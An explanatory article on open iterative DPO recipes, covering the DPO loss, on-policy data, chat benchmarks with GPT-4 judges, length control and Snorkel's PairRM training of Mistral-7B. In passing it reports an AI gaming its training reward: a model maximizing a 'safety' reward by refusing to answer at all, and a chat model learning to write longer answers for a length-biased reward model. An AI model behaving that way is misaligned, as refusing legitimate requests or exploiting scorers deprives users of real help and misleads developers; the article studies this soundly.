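# Open-source iterative DPO recipes, 2023 to 2025: how they worked and whether their gains held up

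## What is iterative DPO, and what must a complete recipe specify?

Iterative direct preference optimization (iterative DPO) trains a chat model in rounds. In each round, the model answers a set of prompts several times, a second model scores the answers, and training makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely. The updated model then writes the answers for the next round. The method became widely known through small open models in 2024. Snorkel AI applied it to Mistral-7B, researchers at Salesforce and the University of Illinois applied it to Meta's Llama-3-8B in the RLHFlow project, and another team used it to build Storm-7B. All three groups reported high scores on benchmarks in which a language model, instead of a person, picks the better of two answers.

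### How developers make a chat model

The first stage is pretraining, in which a network learns to predict the next word fragment across a very large body of text. The resulting model can continue almost any text but does not reliably answer questions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it to answer them, using example prompts with good answers. The last stage, preference training, uses comparisons between answers, which people often find easier to supply than good answers of their own.

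The order of SFT and preference training matters. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) tried preference training on a model that had not gone through SFT, and the model learned nothing useful from the feedback.

Before 2023, the usual method for the last stage was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a reward model, which scores answers in place of a human judge. They then train the chat model to earn high scores, using a reinforcement learning algorithm, typically proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO is hard to tune. It also needs up to four large models in memory at once, which strains open projects with few graphics processors (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024, *RLHF Workflow*). DPO has the same goal but doesn't use reinforcement learning.

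### From comparisons to a training loss

The raw material is the preference pair: a prompt $x$ with two answers, the chosen one $y_w$ and the rejected one $y_l$. To learn from pairs, one needs an assumption about how the quality of answers leads to choices between them. The common assumption is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. Every answer $y$ has a hidden score, its reward $r(x,y)$, and the probability that a judge chooses $y_1$ over $y_2$ depends only on the gap between their rewards:

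$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give each answer a 50% chance of being chosen, and a lead of 1 gives the answer with the higher reward a 73% chance. This is a simplification, because one score per answer cannot represent a judge who chooses A over B, B over C and C over A.

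Chasing reward alone goes wrong quickly. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Gibbs Sampling from Human Feedback*, give the example of a model that maximizes a "safety" reward by declining to answer at all. Developers therefore add a penalty for drifting away from a trusted starting point:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta} \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

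Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, with weights $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that it writes answer $y$ to prompt $x$. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts and the model's own answers. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is frozen and is usually the SFT model. The KL divergence measures how far the model in training has moved from the reference model. It is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over answers from the model in training, and it equals zero when the two models are identical. The positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

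This KL-regularized objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, took as their starting point:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The best model $\pi^*$ is the reference model with each answer's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. The factor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible answer, so the formula is of little direct use. But one can turn it around and write the reward in terms of the model:

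$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. What remains contains nothing but probabilities that the two models can supply. Putting $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$ and fitting it to the observed choices gives the DPO loss for one pair:

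$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Training lowers the average of this quantity over all pairs, much as in supervised learning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the KL penalty is no longer a separate term because it is implicit in the use of the reference model inside the logarithms. *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (2026) still uses this formulation.

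### One pair with numbers

This example uses $\beta = 0.1$, as Tunstall and colleagues did. At the start of training, the model and the reference are the same, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) = \log 2 = 0.693$.

Suppose that after some training the log-ratio is +2 for the chosen answer and −3 for the rejected one. The model is now about 7.4 times as likely as the reference to write the chosen answer, and about a twentieth as likely to write the rejected one. The margin, meaning the quantity inside $\sigma$, is

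$$0.1 \times \big(2 - (-3)\big) = 0.5$$

and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0.5) = 0.474$.

The odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one have increased by a factor of $e^5$, or about 148, yet the implied probability that the chosen answer is preferred is only 62%. At $\beta = 0.1$, a model has to move far from its reference before the loss gets small.

How strongly a pair affects the model also depends on the margin. Rafailov and colleagues show that each pair's gradient is weighted by $\sigma(-\text{margin})$, which is 0.5 at the start and 0.378 in the example. If the log-ratios were swapped, the loss would be 0.974 and the weight 0.622, so pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order get the most weight. When they removed this weight, the model could degenerate.

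The loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios. Log-ratios of −1 and −6 also give a margin of 0.5 and a loss of 0.474, even though the model has become less likely to write the chosen answer. A falling loss is therefore weak evidence of better answers. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes that, in general, no theorem establishes how much expected reward rises when the DPO loss falls.

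### Why a fixed dataset goes stale

The DPO loss doesn't depend on where the two answers came from, so a developer can download a public set of preference pairs and start training. In the original procedure, the reference model generates both answers to each prompt, people label them, and training runs on that fixed collection. Rafailov and colleagues expected most users to reuse public datasets instead. Both approaches are offline, meaning that no new comparisons are added during training.

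The weakness is that the loss constrains only the answers that appear in the data. Xiong and colleagues consider an extreme case where the dataset is infinitely large, but the model that generated it never produces some answer that the ideal model would give. The loss can then reach its minimum no matter what probability the trained model assigns to that answer. Generating the data with the SFT model solves this in theory, because that model gives every answer a nonzero probability. But the best answers may still be so rare that no dataset of practical size would contain them.

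The same problem occurs in more ordinary cases. Suppose an SFT model often ignores half of a two-part question, and a dataset of preference pairs penalizes this. Once the model stops doing it, further training on those pairs widens the probability gap between answers it would no longer write, and none of the pairs contain the mistakes it makes now.

The distances involved are large. Dong and colleagues cite an experiment from Anthropic's 2022 work on RLHF in which trained models gave their answers, on average, more than $e^{25}$ (about 72 billion) times the probability the initial model did. They also compared two of Google's chat models, treating Gemma-7B as the source of the data and Gemma-2B as the model to train, and found an average KL divergence of 456.4 over 15,000 prompts.

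Offline training can still work well. Xiong and colleagues observe that the most impressive DPO results up to then came mostly from data written by much stronger models such as ChatGPT, whose answers are close to ideal for a mid-sized model to learn from. They liken this to distillation, in which a model learns to copy a stronger model's behavior. This approach doesn't help a developer whose model is already the strongest available.

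On-policy data, meaning answers from the model in training, are supposed to close the gap. If the current model generates both answers, the pair contains outputs it actually produces, including its latest mistakes. Even the best of eight samples stays close to the model's own distribution, with a KL divergence of at most $\log 8 - 7/8$, or about 1.2.

Open recipes usually generate new answers in each round, but they don't update the source of the labels. In the iterative projects that Anthropic and Meta ran for Claude and Llama 2, people judged new answers roughly every week, which kept the labels as current as the answers. Open projects could rarely afford this and relied on a reward model trained once, in advance. According to *D2PO* (2024), the preferences used to train that reward model come from a fixed distribution, so its scores may become less reliable as the chat model changes. Xiong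 and colleagues classify any method that never asks for new human feedback as offline, however many samples it draws.

Dong and colleagues conjecture that a loop with a frozen reward model can help because judging answers generalizes better than writing them, so the reward model stays useful on answers somewhat outside its training data. This is plausible, and much of the case for the open recipes depends on it.

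### The loop

With those pieces in place, the generic procedure is short.

1. Take an SFT model and freeze a copy of it as the reference model.
2. Draw a batch of prompts and sample $n$ answers to each from the current model.
3. Score the answers with a reward model, or compare them two at a time with a pairwise ranker.
4. For each prompt, keep one answer as chosen and one as rejected.
5. Train the model with the DPO loss on the new pairs, with or without pairs from earlier rounds.
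6. Return to step 2 with the updated model.

One pass through steps 2 to 5 is a round, though many papers call it an iteration. DPO was attractive because it needed no separate reward model, but the loop uses one again to label answers. No stronger model writes any of the answers, so the chat model gets new information only from the prompts and the scores, and a fault in the scoring recurs in every round. If the reward model gives long answers higher scores, the chat model learns to write longer answers, which the same reward model then scores in the next round. For this reason, the training loss for Storm-7B later included a length term.

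### Where the method came from

The open community already had a good offline recipe by October 2023, when Tunstall and colleagues at Hugging Face released Zephyr-7B, a chat version of Mistral-7B. They first fine-tuned the model on about 200,000 filtered dialogues from UltraChat, a dataset generated by GPT-3.5. For the preference stage they used UltraFeedback, a collection of 64,000 prompts with four answers each. Various language models wrote the answers and GPT-4 scored them, but Zephyr wrote none of them itself. Training took two to four hours on 16 A100 processors. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10, Zephyr scored 7.34, against 6.86 for a Llama-2-Chat model ten times its size.

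Two papers of December 2023 made DPO iterative. One, a theoretical paper by Xiong and colleagues, treated RLHF as a problem of choosing answers under a KL penalty, and proved guarantees for algorithms that alternate between updating the model and collecting new comparisons. A later version, retitled *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, added experiments. In one of them, the team started from Zephyr's SFT model, sampled eight answers per prompt and ran three rounds of DPO with a public reward model, UltraRM-13B. The final model beat offline DPO, but its win rate against GPT-4 Preview on AlpacaEval 2.0 fell from 30.49% to 24.17% after a statistical correction for answer length. Xiong and colleagues suspected that UltraRM-13B was biased toward long answers.

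The name "Iterative DPO" appears in the other paper, *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, by Xu, Lee and colleagues at Meta (2023). Their main proposal was a different loss, and they ran iterative DPO for comparison. They started from a Llama-7B SFT model and trained it with DPO on 10,000 human-labeled pairs. The resulting model wrote four answers to each of 20,000 further prompts, a reward model scored them, and the best and worst answers to each prompt became a new pair. They then went back to the SFT model and trained it on the old and new pairs together. In an automatic comparison with OpenAI's Davinci-003 on 805 prompts, the win rate rose from 50.2% to 53.6%, averaged over three training runs. Their own loss reached 54.7% with the same procedure.

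A gain of 3.4 points is modest, and its cause is unclear. The second training run used three times as many prompts as the first and added a reward model's judgements. Isolating the benefit of fresh samples would require running DPO on the same 20,000 prompts with another model's answers, which Xu and colleagues did not do.

### What a complete recipe has to state

Repeating such a result requires at least eight pieces of information. The table lists them for Zephyr, the offline case, and for Meta's iterative DPO run.

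| Choice | Zephyr (Tunstall and colleagues) | Iterative DPO (Xu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Mistral-7B after SFT on UltraChat | Llama-7B after SFT on 10,000 examples |
| Prompt set | 64,000 from UltraFeedback | 10,000 with human-labeled pairs, then 20,000 without labels |
| Samples per prompt | None of its own; four answers from other models | 4 |
| Reward model | None; GPT-4 scores from the dataset | A public model trained on human preferences |
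| Pair selection | Highest score against a random one of the other three | Highest score against lowest |
| Reference model | The SFT model | Not stated for the DPO runs |
| Old pairs kept? | Does not arise | Yes |
| Rounds of sampling | 0 | 1 |

Pair selection and the number of samples can change the outcome, even though they look like details. Tunstall and colleagues picked the rejected answer at random instead of taking the lowest-scored one, because this gave more variety and made the task harder. Pairing the best and worst of several samples produces the widest gap in score, and also in length if the reward model gives higher scores to long answers. The gap also depends on the number of samples, because the best and worst of eight answers are usually further apart than the best and worst of four.

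A complete recipe must specify whether the original SFT model stays the reference throughout or the latest model replaces it after every round. With replacement, the penalty limits each round separately and the drift adds up, a difference that Xiong and colleagues point to in earlier reinforcement learning methods. Under the exact solution above, if the reward function stays the same and every round reaches its optimum, three rounds with a moving reference and $\beta = 0.1$ end at the same model as a single round with $\beta = 0.033$. Two recipes can therefore report the same $\beta$ but allow very different amounts of drift. The starting weights for each round are a separate choice. Xu and colleagues restarted from the SFT model, whereas Dong and colleagues continued from the previous round's model.

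Round counts are also hard to compare. Xu and colleagues count two iterations, including the initial training on human pairs, but the model wrote new answers only once. Keeping pairs from earlier rounds gives each round more data, but it includes answers that the current model may no longer produce.

In this field, "open recipe" loosely means any project whose developers have published the weights, the training data or the code. Few published all three, though Tunstall and colleagues did, as did Dong and colleagues. An open recipe can still depend on a closed model, such as GPT-4, which supplied the scores in UltraFeedback. It may also leave some of the eight choices unrecorded, because a team can release weights that anyone may download and test without releasing what someone else would need to train them again.

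## How do AlpacaEval 2.0, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench score a chat model?

The usual tests for open chat models in 2024 were AlpacaEval 2.0, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. Each has a fixed list of prompts and uses a version of GPT-4 to judge the model's answers. They use a judge model because a program can't mark open-ended writing, such as a travel blog post, against an answer key, and human evaluation is slow and expensive.

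In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested whether such a judge can replace human judges. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts in 85% of comparisons, while the experts agreed with each other in 81%. But when GPT-4 compared two very similar answers in both orders, it gave the same verdict only 65% of the time, and otherwise it mostly favored the first answer. To test for length bias, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and padded each with a reworded copy of its list. GPT-4 preferred the padded version in 9% of cases, while two weaker judges, GPT-3.5 and Claude v1, did so in 91%.

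The same paper introduced Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask two anonymous models the same question and vote for the better answer. Its ranking became the usual standard for checking automatic benchmarks.

In the table, GPT-4 Preview is the model that OpenAI released as gpt-4-1106-preview, also known as GPT-4 Turbo.

| | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard-Auto v0.1 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
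| Prompts | 805, one turn each | 500, one turn each | 80, two turns each |
| Content | Mostly simple instructions | Hard, mostly technical requests | Eight categories, from writing to coding |
| Baseline | GPT-4 Preview | GPT-4-0314 | None |
| Judge | GPT-4 Preview | GPT-4 Preview | GPT-4 |
| Judgements per model | 805 | 1,000 | 160 |
| Score | Win rate, raw or length-controlled | Win rate derived from a fitted model | Average grade from 1 to 10 |

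### MT-Bench

MT-Bench, by Zheng and colleagues, has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories, and each question has a follow-up. In one example, the model has to write a blog post about a trip to Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. GPT-4 grades each answer from 1 to 10, and the model's score is the average of the 160 grades.

MT-Bench scores are close together near the top of the scale. In 2023, GPT-3.5 scored 7.94 and GPT-4, which is also the judge, scored 8.99, so Zephyr-7B, at 7.34, was already within two points of the judge. Zheng and colleagues warned that grading answers one at a time may miss small differences between models, and that the grades may shift if the judge changes. They also found GPT-4 unreliable at grading math. In a test with ten questions, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 judgements, but in only 3 when it first solved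 each problem separately and used its own solution as a reference.

### AlpacaEval 2.0

The AlpacaEval instructions resemble what people typed into the web demo of Alpaca, an early chat model from Stanford. They average 165 characters, according to EvalScope's *alpaca eval* page. Tatsu Lab's *AlpacaEval Leaderboard*, the benchmark's own site, describes them as mainly simple.

GPT-4 Preview wrote the baseline answers and also serves as judge. It sees the model's answer and the baseline's in random order and names the better one with a single token. The benchmark uses the probability of that token, not just the verdict, so a narrow preference might count as 0.55 and a clear one as 0.98 (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026, *JudgeArena*). The raw win rate is the average of these values over the 805 prompts, as a percentage. A model gets 50% if the judge finds its answers exactly as good as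 the baseline's.

The first version of AlpacaEval used Davinci-003 as its baseline, as Xu and colleagues did in their iterative DPO experiment. Davinci-003 is much weaker than the AlpacaEval 2.0 baseline, so a 50% win rate against it is much easier to reach.

When the same model is both baseline and judge, it may favor its own answers, though this was a smaller problem than bias toward longer answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) tried Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large as judges instead in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. The win rates changed, but the order of the five models they compared did not.

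### How length control works

Dubois and colleagues wanted to know what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. Nobody can observe this directly, so they fit a regression to the judge's past verdicts and use it to predict the result at equal length. For a prompt $x$, with answer $y_m$ from the tested model and $y_b$ from the baseline, the predicted probability that the tested model wins is

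$$P(m \text{ wins} \mid x) = \sigma\Bigg(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\tanh\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{len}(y_m) - \mathrm{len}(y_b)}{\mathrm{std}\big(\mathrm{len}(y_m) - \mathrm{len}(y_b)\big)}\right)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Bigg)$$

where $\sigma$ is the same function as in the Bradley-Terry model.

The model term is the general difference in quality between the two models, according to the judge. Here $\theta_m$ and $\theta_b$ are single numbers, not network weights.

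The length term divides the difference in length between the two answers by the standard deviation of that difference across prompts, then applies the tanh function to keep the result between −1 and 1. An answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's gets a value of 0.76, and one three standard deviations longer gets 0.995, so additional length soon makes little difference. The coefficient $\phi_{m,b}$ measures how strongly the verdicts on this model depend on length.

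The instruction term accounts for differences between prompts. In it, $\gamma_x$ represents how difficult prompt $x$ is for the baseline, and $\psi_m - \psi_b$ measures how much the tested model's results depend on that difficulty. A model that is weaker overall may still do well on prompts where GPT-4 Preview struggles.

Dubois and colleagues first estimate the 805 difficulty values from all models on the leaderboard together, with $\psi_m - \psi_b$ fixed at one. They then keep those values and fit the other coefficients for each model separately, so adding a new model leaves every earlier score unchanged.

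To get the LC win rate, set the two lengths equal. The fraction inside tanh becomes zero, $\tanh(0) = 0$, and the length term disappears:

$$\text{LC win rate} = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sigma\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big)\Big]$$

For example, leaving out instruction difficulty, if the model term for a prompt is −1.0 and the tested model's answer is long enough to make the length term +0.4, the predicted win probability is $\sigma(-0.6)$, or 35%. Length control removes the length term, which gives $\sigma(-1.0)$, or 27%, so the extra length adds 8 percentage points. If the answer is shorter than the baseline's by the same amount, the length term is −0.4 and the probability is 20%, which length control raises to 27%.

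Because $\phi_{m,b}$ is specific to each model, the correction can lower two models' scores by different amounts even when their answers are equally long.

A developer could try to exploit this by truncating every answer on which the model does badly. The regression would then attribute the losses to length and predict a high win rate at equal length. Dubois and colleagues simulated this with GPT-4's answers. The truncated answers had a raw win rate of 3.7%, but the regression gave them an LC win rate of 25.9% without a penalty on $\phi_{m,b}$. Adding a mild penalty, which makes the fit attribute poor results to the model before length, lowered the manipulated score to 12.2%, still about three times the raw win rate.

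### Does the correction work?

Dubois and colleagues ran six models with their standard prompts, with a request to be concise, and with a request for as much detail as possible. GPT-4 Preview's raw win rate against its own standard answers ranged from 22.9% when asked to be concise to 64.3% when asked for detail. Its length-controlled (LC) win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%.

Among the other models, Mixtral-8x7B's LC win rate barely moved, but Claude 2.1's went from 18.2% to 30.3%. That is a spread of 12 points, compared with 15 before the length correction. Some of that spread may not be bias, because a model told to be brief may leave out something useful.

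The other test was agreement with human votes on Chatbot Arena, measured by Spearman correlation, which compares rankings and equals 1 when they are identical. Across 38 models, the correlation rose from 0.94 for the raw win rate to 0.98 for the LC win rate. This improvement is uncertain because its p-value was 0.07, above the conventional threshold of 0.05.

Two simpler corrections did slightly worse than the regression. One averages the win rate separately over prompts where the model's answer is longer and prompts where it is shorter. It reached a correlation of 0.95 but was easy to manipulate, since truncating bad answers raised the score by 40.8 points. The other divides the win rate by a function of the average length difference. It reached 0.96 and was harder to manipulate by truncation than the regression, but its result no longer behaves like a win rate, where 50% means a tie.

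Length control did not improve the correlation with Chatbot Arena in a later test on newer models. In *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025) compared benchmark scores for 23 models with a style-adjusted Arena ranking from April 2025. The correlation was 0.746 for the LC win rate and 0.761 for the raw win rate. Liu and colleagues suspect that the stronger models in their sample are harder to rank. The main reason to use the LC win rate is therefore that it is less affected by verbosity, which matters for iterative DPO because answers can get longer in every round.

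### Arena-Hard

LMSYS, the research group behind Chatbot Arena, built Arena-Hard-Auto v0.1 from questions that visitors typed into that site. According to its April 2024 blog post, *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, LMSYS first grouped 200,000 queries into more than 4,000 topics. It then used GPT models to count how many of seven criteria each query met, including specificity, domain knowledge and problem-solving. Finally, it drew two prompts from each of 250 high-scoring topics.

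The judge first writes its own answer to the prompt, then picks one of five verdicts, from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". It judges every pair twice, with the order swapped, to offset its bias toward the first answer. LMSYS fits a Bradley-Terry model to the verdicts, giving "much better" more weight than a narrower win, and converts the result into a win rate against GPT-4-0314. A score of 20 therefore doesn't mean that the judge preferred the model's answer in exactly 20% of comparisons.

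Arena-Hard v0.1 had no length control. LMSYS tested for length bias by giving GPT-3.5 Turbo different system prompts (standing instructions that apply to every answer). Telling it to explain things in as much detail as possible lengthened its answers from 328 to 421 tokens (word fragments) on average and raised its score from 23.2 to 29.9. Telling it to be "chatty" lengthened them to 361 tokens but raised the score only to 23.9. The judge evidently wasn't rewarding length alone, and detailed answers may be more helpful. Still, a developer could gain more than six points without any training. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) later added an optional correction for length and formatting.

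### Confidence intervals and separability

A different set of 500 prompts would have produced somewhat different scores. LMSYS estimates how different by bootstrapping. It draws a new set of verdicts at random from the existing ones, allowing repeats, and recomputes the scores. It does this 100 times, and the range containing the middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval.

In April 2024, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 20.6 on Arena-Hard (interval 18.1 to 22.4) and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 scored 12.6 (11.0 to 13.9). These intervals don't overlap, so the benchmark separates the two models. GPT-3.5 Turbo's November 2023 version scored 18.9 (17.3 to 21.0). Its interval overlaps with Llama's, so the 1.7-point gap between them could be noise.

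Separability is the percentage of model pairs whose intervals do not overlap. LMSYS calculated it for 20 leading models, which make 190 pairs:

| | Arena-Hard v0.1 | AlpacaEval 2.0 LC | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | 87.4% (166 pairs) | 83.2% (158 pairs) | 22.6% (43 pairs) |
| Agreement with Chatbot Arena | 89.1% | 81.2% | 26.1% |
| Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena | 94.1% | 90.8% | 91.3% |

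The agreement score covers pairs of models that Chatbot Arena separates with confidence. A benchmark gets +1 for each pair it confidently ranks in the same order, −1 for each it confidently ranks in the opposite order, and 0 for each it cannot separate. MT-Bench's rank correlation is as good as AlpacaEval's, but it has only 80 questions, so its confidence intervals are too wide to distinguish most pairs. A gain of 0.1 or 0.2 on MT-Bench is therefore weak evidence that a training recipe worked.

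The comparison somewhat favors Arena-Hard, because LMSYS devised the agreement measure and Arena-Hard's prompts come from the same site as the ranking it is compared against.

An AlpacaEval win rate of 30% on 805 prompts has a margin of error of about three points in either direction if each verdict is treated as a plain win or loss. This is a rough upper estimate, because the judge's fractional verdicts vary less than wins and losses do.

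Arena-Hard's confidence intervals don't include the effect of choosing a different judge. When LMSYS replaced GPT-4 Preview with Claude 3 Opus, Yi-34B-Chat's score rose from 23.1 to 46.6, though its interval under the original judge was only about two points either way. Agreement with Chatbot Arena fell to 66.7% with Claude as judge. LMSYS found that Claude was more lenient about small errors, especially in code and math.

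### What has replaced them

The original versions of AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard are now hard to run. OpenAI shut off their judge, GPT-4 Preview, on March 26, 2026, according to a user's post in the *Deprecation notice* thread on its developer forum. *OpenAI model deprecations on March 26, 2026*, a help page from the automation company Make, also lists GPT-4-0314 among that day's retirements. The baseline answers survive as files, but OpenAI no longer offers the original judge for scoring new ones. AlpacaEval's official leaderboard was last updated on December 27, 2024, according to Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*

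Some developers have kept the prompts and changed the judge. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025), on a family of open models, gives LC win rates with GPT-4.1 as judge, which cut the cost by about 90%. Those figures are not comparable with LC win rates from 2024. In discussing AlpacaEval, the report notes that good chat tests are scarce and not very diverse, and says that a smaller lab is "incentivized to maximize the benchmark—even if we don't like it".

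Arena-Hard v2.0, the successor to v0.1, has 750 prompts. The baseline is OpenAI's o3-mini for the 500 hard prompts and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash for the 250 creative-writing prompts. GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 judges the answers, and the scoring corrects for length and formatting. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses this version. DPO research has been slower to adopt it, and *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) still uses AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard v0.1 and MT-Bench. RLHF Book's *Lecture 12* describes a shift in evaluating the strongest models, from chat benchmarks to sandboxes where models carry out tasks as agents.

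JudgeArena, software that Lushtaku and colleagues released in August 2026, runs all of these chat benchmarks with interchangeable judges, including open models that no company can withdraw. With the open model Gemma-4-31B as judge, Qwen3.5-9B had a win rate of 78% on AlpacaEval and 81% on Arena-Hard v0.1, but only 50% on v2.0. These results are not comparable with 2024 scores because the judge and scoring prompt differ from the originals. They suggest that the old baselines are no longer hard to beat, even for a 9-billion-parameter model.

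## How did Snorkel train Mistral-7B with PairRM?

Snorkel AI sells software that companies use to label training data. In January 2024 it ran the generic loop with parts that were already public: a chat model from Mistral AI, prompts from UltraFeedback, a ranker called PairRM and Hugging Face's DPO code. The result was a 7-billion-parameter model called Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO. On January 24, Snorkel AI (2024) announced that the model had come second on the AlpacaEval 2.0 leaderboard, behind GPT-4 Turbo.

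### The recipe

Snorkel AI trained Mistral-7B in three rounds, according to the *Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO* model card. In each round, the current model generated five answers to each of 20,000 prompts, and PairRM ranked them. DPO then trained the model to prefer the top-ranked answer over the bottom-ranked one, and the next round started from the updated model.

| Choice | Snorkel's recipe |
|---|---|
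| Starting model | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which Mistral AI had already tuned for chat |
| Prompt set | About 20,000 per round, from UltraFeedback |
| Samples per prompt | 5 |
| Reward model | PairRM, a pairwise ranker |
| Pair selection | Top-ranked against bottom-ranked |
| Reference model | Not stated; probably the latest model |
| Old pairs kept? | Not stated; probably not |
| Rounds of sampling | 3 |

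The two entries marked "probably" are inferences. Snorkel released its preference pairs with a separate training and test split for each round, and trained each round on the split with the matching number, which suggests that it didn't reuse pairs from earlier rounds. It also formatted the data for the Zephyr recipe, in which the model that enters DPO training is also the reference model. If Snorkel reran that recipe on each new model, the reference model changed every round.

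It is unclear from the card whether all three rounds used the same 20,000 prompts, but they probably didn't. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) reused Snorkel's splits in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* and reported a total of about 60,000 prompts, nearly all of UltraFeedback. An outside developer's training log, *zephyr-7b-dpo-lora-pairrm*, supports the figure of 20,000 for a single round. In that run on Snorkel's data, 1,200 steps of 16 pairs covered 96% of the training set, so the full set had 20,000 pairs.

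Snorkel built its preference pairs only from answers generated by Mistral-7B or its updated versions, discarding the answers that came with UltraFeedback. Zephyr, by contrast, had learned from other models' answers.

### How PairRM compares two answers

PairRM reads the prompt and two answers together instead of scoring each answer alone. Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023), in *LLM-Blender*, developed this design to pick the best of eleven open models' answers to the same prompt. They argued that good answers often differ too subtly for separate scoring to distinguish them. That argument should apply at least as well to five samples from one model.

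Their ranker joins the prompt $x$ and the answers $y_i$ and $y_j$ into one sequence, with a special marker before each part. A transformer network processes the whole sequence, so what it computes about one answer can depend on the other. A small network on top then gives each answer a score. The difference between the two scores is the ranker's confidence that $y_i$ is better:

$$s_{ij} = s^{\,i}_{(i,j)} - s^{\,j}_{(i,j)}$$

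An answer's score can therefore change with the answer it is compared with and with the order of the two. Jiang and colleagues shuffled the answers during training to reduce the effect of order, and their full ranking method compares every pair in both orders. For five answers, that means 20 comparisons per prompt, or 400,000 in a round of 20,000 prompts.

Their default way to turn the comparisons into a ranking, called MaxLogits, adds up an answer's confidence values against all the others:

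$$S_i = \sum_{j \neq i} \big(s_{ij} - s_{ji}\big)$$

The table illustrates this with invented numbers. Each row shows the ranker's confidence in that row's answer when that answer comes first in the pair.

| First answer | vs A | vs B | vs C | vs D | vs E | MaxLogits score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | +1.0 | +0.4 | +2.0 | −0.5 | 5.0 |
| B | −0.8 | – | −0.3 | +0.9 | −1.2 | −2.8 |
| C | −0.2 | +0.5 | – | +1.5 | +0.3 | 3.6 |
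| D | −1.8 | −1.1 | −1.5 | – | −2.0 | −13.0 |
| E | +0.7 | +1.0 | −0.1 | +2.2 | – | 7.2 |

E's row adds up to 3.8 and its column to −3.4, so its score is 7.2. The ranking is E, A, C, B, D, and Snorkel's rule would make E the chosen answer and D the rejected one. E beats A, A beats C, and C beats E. Counting wins would leave those three tied at six each, but MaxLogits separates them because it also accounts for the confidence of each verdict.

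Jiang and colleagues also offer a method that goes through the list once and keeps the winner of each comparison. It needs only four comparisons for five answers, but it is designed to find the best answer, and Snorkel also needed the worst. Snorkel does not specify its ranking method.

In an example from the LLM-Blender team's model card for PairRM, the prompt is "hello, how are you!" and PairRM ranks "hi! I am fine, thanks!" first, "bye!" second and "get out!" last. Snorkel's rule would make a preference pair from the first and last replies and drop "bye!". DPO uses only which answer won, so a pair with an obvious winner enters the loss in the same way as a pair that PairRM could barely separate.

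### Who labeled PairRM's training data

The ranker in the 2023 paper learned from automatic metrics that measure how closely an answer resembles a reference text. PairRM is a later version that learned from preferences. It has 0.4 billion parameters and builds on DeBERTa-v3-large, a Microsoft model designed for analyzing text. The LLM-Blender team trained it on six datasets, all described as "human-preference" data in the model card.

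That label is only partly right. People made the choices in four of the six datasets: Anthropic's dialogue comparisons, OpenAI's comparisons of summaries, OpenAI's comparisons of web-researched answers, and votes from Chatbot Arena. But GPT-4 scored the answers in UltraFeedback, and the sixth dataset has "synthetic" in its name.

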